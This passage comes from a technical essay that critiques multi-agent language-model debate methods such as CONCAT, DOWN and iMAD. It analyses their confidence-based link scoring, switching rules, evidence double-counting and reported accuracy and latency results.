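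The program then scores every link from one leader to another and cuts the low-scoring ones. Each leader revises its answer once after reading the messages sent over the remaining links, while the other agents keep their first answers. In a final call, the program gives the language model all five agents' answers, plus test results for coding problems, and the model writes the group's answer.

If there are only two groups, the link on which the less confident leader reads the more confident one always scores higher, because all three terms of the score favor that direction. With the usual way of calculating percentiles, the cutoff removes the other link. So only the less confident leader reads the other, unless both scores are negative. A program that just compared q with c would make the same choice.

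Comparing leaders ignores how many agents support each answer. Suppose three agents answer A with confidences of 80%, 75% and 75%, and two answer B with 90% and 75%. If their errors are independent, the odds favor A by 36 to 27. CONCAT would show B to A's leader, and if that leader switched, the three-to-two majority would move from A to B. If the agents mostly share their errors, the other supporters add little evidence and B may well be the better choice, but the score is the same in both cases.

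The equations for revising and combining answers include the answers but not their confidence. A leader therefore can't compare c with q, even though the program used both to decide what the leader should read.

### The score that CONCAT runs

CONCAT doesn't use the exact benefit, b, that produces its threshold. When two leaders' answers have nothing in common, it calculates

score = 4c(1 − c)q − α(1 + 2c)/(2 + 2c + 2q) + α(1 − c),

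with α set to 0.2. Ma and colleagues call the three terms the correction gain, the inertia discount and epistemic openness. The discount stands for a model's tendency to stick to its answer, and openness for the greater value of information to an uncertain agent.

At c = 0.9 and q = 0.95, the score is 0.342 − 0.098 + 0.020, or +0.26, but the exact benefit is −0.22. The table compares the score with the exact benefit in other cases. The last column gives the increase in the agent's chance of being right if it hears of the disagreement and follows the switching rule.

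| c | q | Exact benefit | CONCAT's score | Gain from listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.257 | +0.856 | 0.714 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.073 | +0.316 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.108 | +0.520 | 0.385 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.221 | +0.264 | 0.357 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | +0.020 | −0.017 | 1.000 |

The difference comes from two steps in the appendix. Ma and colleagues first replace the exact formula with a straight line that touches it at q = 0.5:

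b ≈ (1 − 2c) + 4c(1 − c)(q − 0.5).

This line is the tangent for an agent that switches. An agent with c above 0.5 would keep its answer at q = 0.5, so its exact benefit there is zero and falls as q rises, but the line starts well below zero and rises. At c = 0.9 and q = 0.95, the line gives −0.64, while the exact benefit is −0.22.

They then keep only the part of the line that contains q and drop the intercept, 1 − 4c + 2c², which is −0.98 at c = 0.9. Dropping it changes −0.64 to +0.34, and the other two terms bring this to +0.26.

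Ma and colleagues justify the straight line partly by noting that the exact formula becomes numerically unstable as c approaches 1, because it divides by a number close to zero. A program that compares q with c avoids the division.

The appendix uses the exact threshold to justify cutting links with a negative score, but the score doesn't change sign at that threshold. For an 80% agent, the exact threshold is a challenger accuracy of 94.1%, while the score is positive for any challenger above about 15%. For an agent above about 97.6%, the score is negative even for a challenger that is never wrong.

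At moderate confidence, these errors partly cancel the mistake in the threshold. Using the exact benefit would cut the link from a 90% challenger to an 80% agent, but the score keeps it. The score also correctly ranks challengers by reliability for any one reader, but it can misrank links across readers. For example, a link between two leaders who are both 60% reliable can't improve accuracy, yet it scores 0.556, slightly higher than the 0.553 for a link from a 95% challenger to an 80% agent.

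### Accuracy and latency

Ma and colleagues tested CONCAT on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The table gives average accuracy and response time for CONCAT, ordinary debate among five agents, and a majority vote over five independent answers from one model.

| Model | CONCAT | Ordinary debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.97%, 41.7 s | 65.37%, 93.8 s | 62.70%, 25.1 s |
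| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.02%, 30.2 s | 85.34%, 60.4 s | 85.11%, 30.4 s |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.77%, 98.5 s | 86.47%, 170.2 s | 86.95%, 91.5 s |

CONCAT took 42% to 56% less time than ordinary debate and came within 0.7 points of it in accuracy. It was clearly more accurate than the vote only on the smallest model, where it was also slower. On the largest model, the vote was faster and more accurate.

The paper doesn't report its headline measure, accuracy divided by response time, for these simpler methods. The measure also favors speed so heavily that a single answer from Qwen2.5-14B, with 74.79% accuracy in 7.6 seconds, would score more than three times as high as CONCAT.

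Removing parts of the system shows where the savings come from. These results are for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Version | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Full CONCAT | 86.02% | 30.2 s |
| All links between leaders kept | 85.26% | 32.0 s |
| No grouping of answers | 84.53% | 46.7 s |
| Links cut at random | 85.79% | 27.0 s |
| Leaders and cuts both random | 84.68% | 26.7 s |

Most of the time saved comes from grouping the answers. Using the score to choose which links to cut adds only 0.23 points over cutting them at random. On MMLU, random cutting did better, with 79.08% against 77.78%, which Ma and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated confidence.

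A difference of 0.23 points is too small to show that the score works. Ma and colleagues tried five values of α on the same three benchmarks and chose 0.2, which had the highest accuracy. Random cutting beat two of the other values and came within 0.1 points of a third.

The response times also vary for unexplained reasons. With α = 0.1, GSM8K took 80.0 seconds instead of 51.2. Ma and colleagues attribute this to CONCAT keeping too many links, but keeping every link took only 52.4 seconds, so something else must have slowed it down.

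### What "dissent strength" adds to disagreement

Ma and colleagues use the term dissent strength for the challenger's confidence, counted only when the agents disagree. They report an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86 for this signal, but disagreement alone could produce that result. Suppose that every exchange that corrects an error involves a disagreement, and that 40% of the other exchanges do too. A score of 1 for any disagreement and 0 for any agreement would then have an AUROC of 0.80. Changing the 40% to any value between 28% and 52% would give an AUROC within the reported range. Ma and colleagues don't report such a baseline. Calculating the AUROC only for pairs that disagree would show how much confidence adds to the signal's predictive value.

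The test also counts an exchange that turns a correct answer into a wrong one as "not helpful", the same as one that changes nothing. A signal could therefore score well by finding challengers that change many answers, both from wrong to correct and from correct to wrong.

The experiments show that a debate restricted to a few leaders can be about as accurate as a full debate and take roughly half the time. They don't test the CONCAT threshold, because the system never runs the formula behind it. They also don't test when an agent should switch, because they don't compare the model's decisions with c and q. A direct test would keep the number of links fixed, compare choosing them by q − c, by the exact benefit, by the running score and at random, and record every corrected answer and every overturned one.

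### When every agent follows the rule

If every agent in a group reads all the others' answers and switches to the most reliable dissenter's answer when that dissenter is more reliable than it is, they all end up with the most reliable member's answer. This is the right result for two agents, but a larger group can do better.

Suppose three agents answer two-option questions with independent errors, and are right 90%, 80% and 80% of the time. If each weaker agent compares itself only with the strongest, it will adopt the strongest agent's answer, and the group will be right 90% of the time. But when both 80% agents say A and the 90% agent says B, the odds favor A by 16 to 9. A weighted vote would choose A in that case, and would be right on 92.8% of all questions. Agents should therefore apply the rule to everyone's answers together, with the adjustments for shared errors, rather than to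 one challenger at a time.

Following the rule also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Before an exchange, an agent with 80% accuracy and a challenger with 90% accuracy agree on 74% of questions, and their shared answer is right 97.3% of the time. After the weaker agent adopts the challenger's answer in every disagreement, they agree on every question, but their shared answer is right only 90% of the time.

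The debate has made the weaker agent more accurate, but it has also made agreement between the agents a weaker sign that an answer is correct. A developer who uses agreement to decide which answers need human review should measure that agreement before the debate starts.

### Counting evidence twice in later rounds

Repeating the rule over several rounds can make agents certain without any new evidence. Suppose one agent is 80% sure of A and the other 90% sure of B. After they exchange answers, both should be 69% sure of B. In the second round, each receives the other's updated answer, which is B with 69% confidence. That answer already takes the recipient's own first answer into account, so it is not new evidence.

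An agent that treats it as new evidence multiplies the odds again.

| Exchange | Odds of B if each report counts as new | Stated probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 5.06 | 84% | 69% |
| 3 | 25.6 | 96% | 69% |
| 4 | 657 | 99.8% | 69% |

The false certainty can also mislead other agents. Suppose a third agent, independently 80% sure of A, joins after the first exchange and hears two agents that are each 69% sure of B. If it treats their opinions as independent, the odds of B become 2.25 × 2.25/4, or 1.27, and it switches. Combining the three original opinions instead gives B odds of 9/(4 × 4), or 0.56, so the third agent should have kept A with 64% confidence.

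To avoid counting the same evidence more than once, a program can store each agent's first answer and calibrated confidence and use them only once. In later rounds, it should change the odds only when an agent contributes something new, such as a test result or an error that others can confirm. An agent that changes its mind because of another agent's answer has not contributed new evidence.

### Why identical agents gain nothing on average

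Choi and colleagues model a debate in which agents update on one another's answers every round. Each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. After reading the group's responses, including its own, the agent adds one to an answer's count for each response that gave that answer.

Suppose five identical agents each start with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. On average, three of the five responses will be correct, and adding all five to an agent's counts gives expected counts of 6 and 4, which is still 60%. In a particular debate, the agent's chance of being right might rise to 80% if all five responses are correct or fall to 30% if none is, but the average over many debates stays at 60%.

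A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale whenever the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included, equals its own. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Similarly, under the switching rule, following a single dissenter neither raises nor lowers accuracy on average when q equals c.

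Voting still helps. In the example, a majority of the five first answers is correct 68.3% of the time. A round of debate lowers this to a calculated 66.7% because the agents have read the same responses and are more likely to be wrong together.

The martingale result depends on how the model's agents use what they read. They keep answering at random in proportion to their counts. If each adopted the majority answer instead, each would be right 68.3% of the time. They also give every response the same weight. Suppose one agent starts with counts of 8 and 2 and another with 9 and 1. After an exchange, their expected chances of being right are 80.8% and 89.2%, so the average stays at 85%. The switching rule would raise both to 90%, because it gives the more reliable answer more weight.

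In experiments with five agents on seven benchmarks, voting without debate averaged 72.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 69.9% for the best debate format. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 76.9% and 73.8%, and the whole difference comes from the two mathematics benchmarks. Voting scored 99% on simple arithmetic, while the best debate format scored 76%, and voting also scored higher on GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, that debate format matched or beat voting.

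Individual accuracy didn't always stay flat either. Over five rounds, the Qwen agents' average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic and rose by one percentage point on common-sense questions. The martingale is therefore a useful baseline, but language models don't always follow it.

Choi and colleagues also tried to make the updates favor correct answers. When agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, average accuracy after two rounds of debate rose from 73.3% to 76.3%, just below the vote's accuracy. When the program used the answer key to keep every correct answer from changing, accuracy after the longest debates rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. Agents often produce the right answer at some point in a debate, but the group has no reliable way to recognize it.

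### Showing agents one another's confidence

If agents usually give one another's answers the wrong weight, stating each agent's confidence might help. Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024) tested this early on in *DebUnc*, using three copies of Mistral-7B. They estimated confidence from token probabilities and either wrote it into the prompt as a number from 1 to 10 or shifted the model's attention toward confident agents' messages.

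| Confidence used | In the prompt | Through attention |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from token entropy | 54% | 55% |
| Perfect, taken from the answer key | 57% | 67% |

Ordinary debate reached 53% accuracy. Weak confidence estimates were part of the problem, with an AUROC of only about 0.62. But even perfect confidence estimates raised accuracy by only four points when the model had to read them in the prompt. The attention method nearly removed the wrong agents' messages and raised accuracy by 14 points, so controlling what the agent read helped this small model much more than telling it which agents to trust.

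More capable models seem to make better use of stated confidence. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Each model answered a question, and then the two took turns revising. Lin and Hooi calibrated the confidence scores separately for each model and prompted the models to pay special attention to them. On MMLU, showing the scores raised accuracy from 78.3% to 83.3% with Llama and from 80.5% to 83.5% with Phi-4.

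Part of this gain could come from how the system settled disagreements. Without scores, it picked one of the two final answers at random, but with scores it took the more confident model's answer. We can separate this effect from better revision by looking at each model's accuracy. With scores, GPT-4o-mini finished at 81.4% and Llama at 83.4%, so a random choice between them would have been right 82.4% of the time. Better revision therefore accounts for about four of the five points, and better selection for about one. However, Llama alone got 82.0%, so the debate improved on the stronger model by only 1.3 points.

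Calibration mattered most for token probabilities. With Phi-4, raw probabilities gave 80.1%, slightly worse than showing no confidence. Calibrating them raised this to 83.5%. Uncalibrated stated confidence did nearly as well, at 82.9%.

Lin and Hooi also counted how often the correct model was the more confident one when the two models disagreed and their confidence differed. With raw token probabilities, it was more confident in 61% of these cases after the first answers but in only 27% one round later. With calibrated scores, the share fell from 67% to 57%. Questions still in dispute after a round are probably harder, and Lin and Hooi had fitted the calibration only to first answers. A developer who wants to use confidence from later rounds should recalibrate it on answers from those rounds.

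### Debating only when confidence is low

The first agent can also use its confidence c to skip the debate when it is already sure. If its peers have reliability q and the value of listening must exceed k to justify consulting them, the agent should consult them only when c is below q − k. A fixed cutoff on c makes sense if q stays about the same from question to question.

*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called DOWN that is built on this principle. One agent answers first. If its average token probability is above a cutoff, the system keeps its answer. Otherwise, three agents debate and see one another's confidence. On 229 questions from StrategyQA, which require several unstated steps of reasoning, DOWN with Llama-3.1-8B got 71.18% right with an average of 2.53 model calls per question, while ordinary debate got 70.08% right with six.

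The savings are clear, but it is uncertain whether accuracy improves. With the same model, DOWN got 70.74% whether it never debated or always did, and debating selectively added one correct answer. Removing the confidence scores from the debate led to seven fewer correct answers, which is better evidence for showing confidence than for the cutoff.

With Llama-3.3-70B, DOWN scored 82.53% and a single agent scored 80.35%, a difference of five questions. But DOWN averaged 1.07 calls per question, which means it debated only about three questions. Debate can't have produced all five extra correct answers, so some must come from another difference, such as the wording of the prompt. Eo and colleagues also chose each cutoff partly by the accuracy it gave, and Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, object that this requires labelled questions from the test itself.

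Low confidence indicates that an answer may be wrong, but not that a debate would correct it. When Fan and colleagues ran a full debate on every question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 11.9% of all answers changed from wrong to right and 6.6% from right to wrong. Another 11.5% were wrong both before and after. Even if a perfect error detector chose which questions to debate, debate would therefore correct only about half of them. No correct answers would be lost, because the detector would never send one to debate.

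Fan and colleagues' system, iMAD, is designed to predict which errors a debate can fix. The first agent answers, argues for an alternative and rates both. A small classifier then uses 41 features of the text, including signs of hesitation, to determine whether to start a debate. Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on two other datasets.

| Method on MedQA | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
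| One agent | 76.6% | 653 |
| DOWN with a fixed cutoff of 0.8 | 79.2% | 1,161 |
| iMAD | 82.0% | 1,300 |
| Debate on every question | 81.9% | 4,034 |

iMAD debated 13.5% of the questions. It corrected 7.1% of all answers and overturned 1.7%, and it missed another 4.8% that a debate would have corrected. On GSM8K, its main benefit was avoiding harm. It skipped debates that would have overturned 11.3% of the answers, and reached 84.8% while full debate reached 76.4%.

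*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* describes a related system, LASE, in which a lead agent answers alone and brings in helpers only when it is unsure. The paper builds on the theory that debate among equals does not change accuracy on average. It reports that LASE is at least as accurate as full debate, often with less than a tenth of the computation.

A gate based only on the first agent can still consult the challenger at the wrong time. In the earlier example, the challenger was better than the agent on easy questions and worse on hard ones, so a low-confidence gate would consult it only on the questions where it was worse. Like the switching rule, the gate needs an estimate of q for the kind of question at hand.
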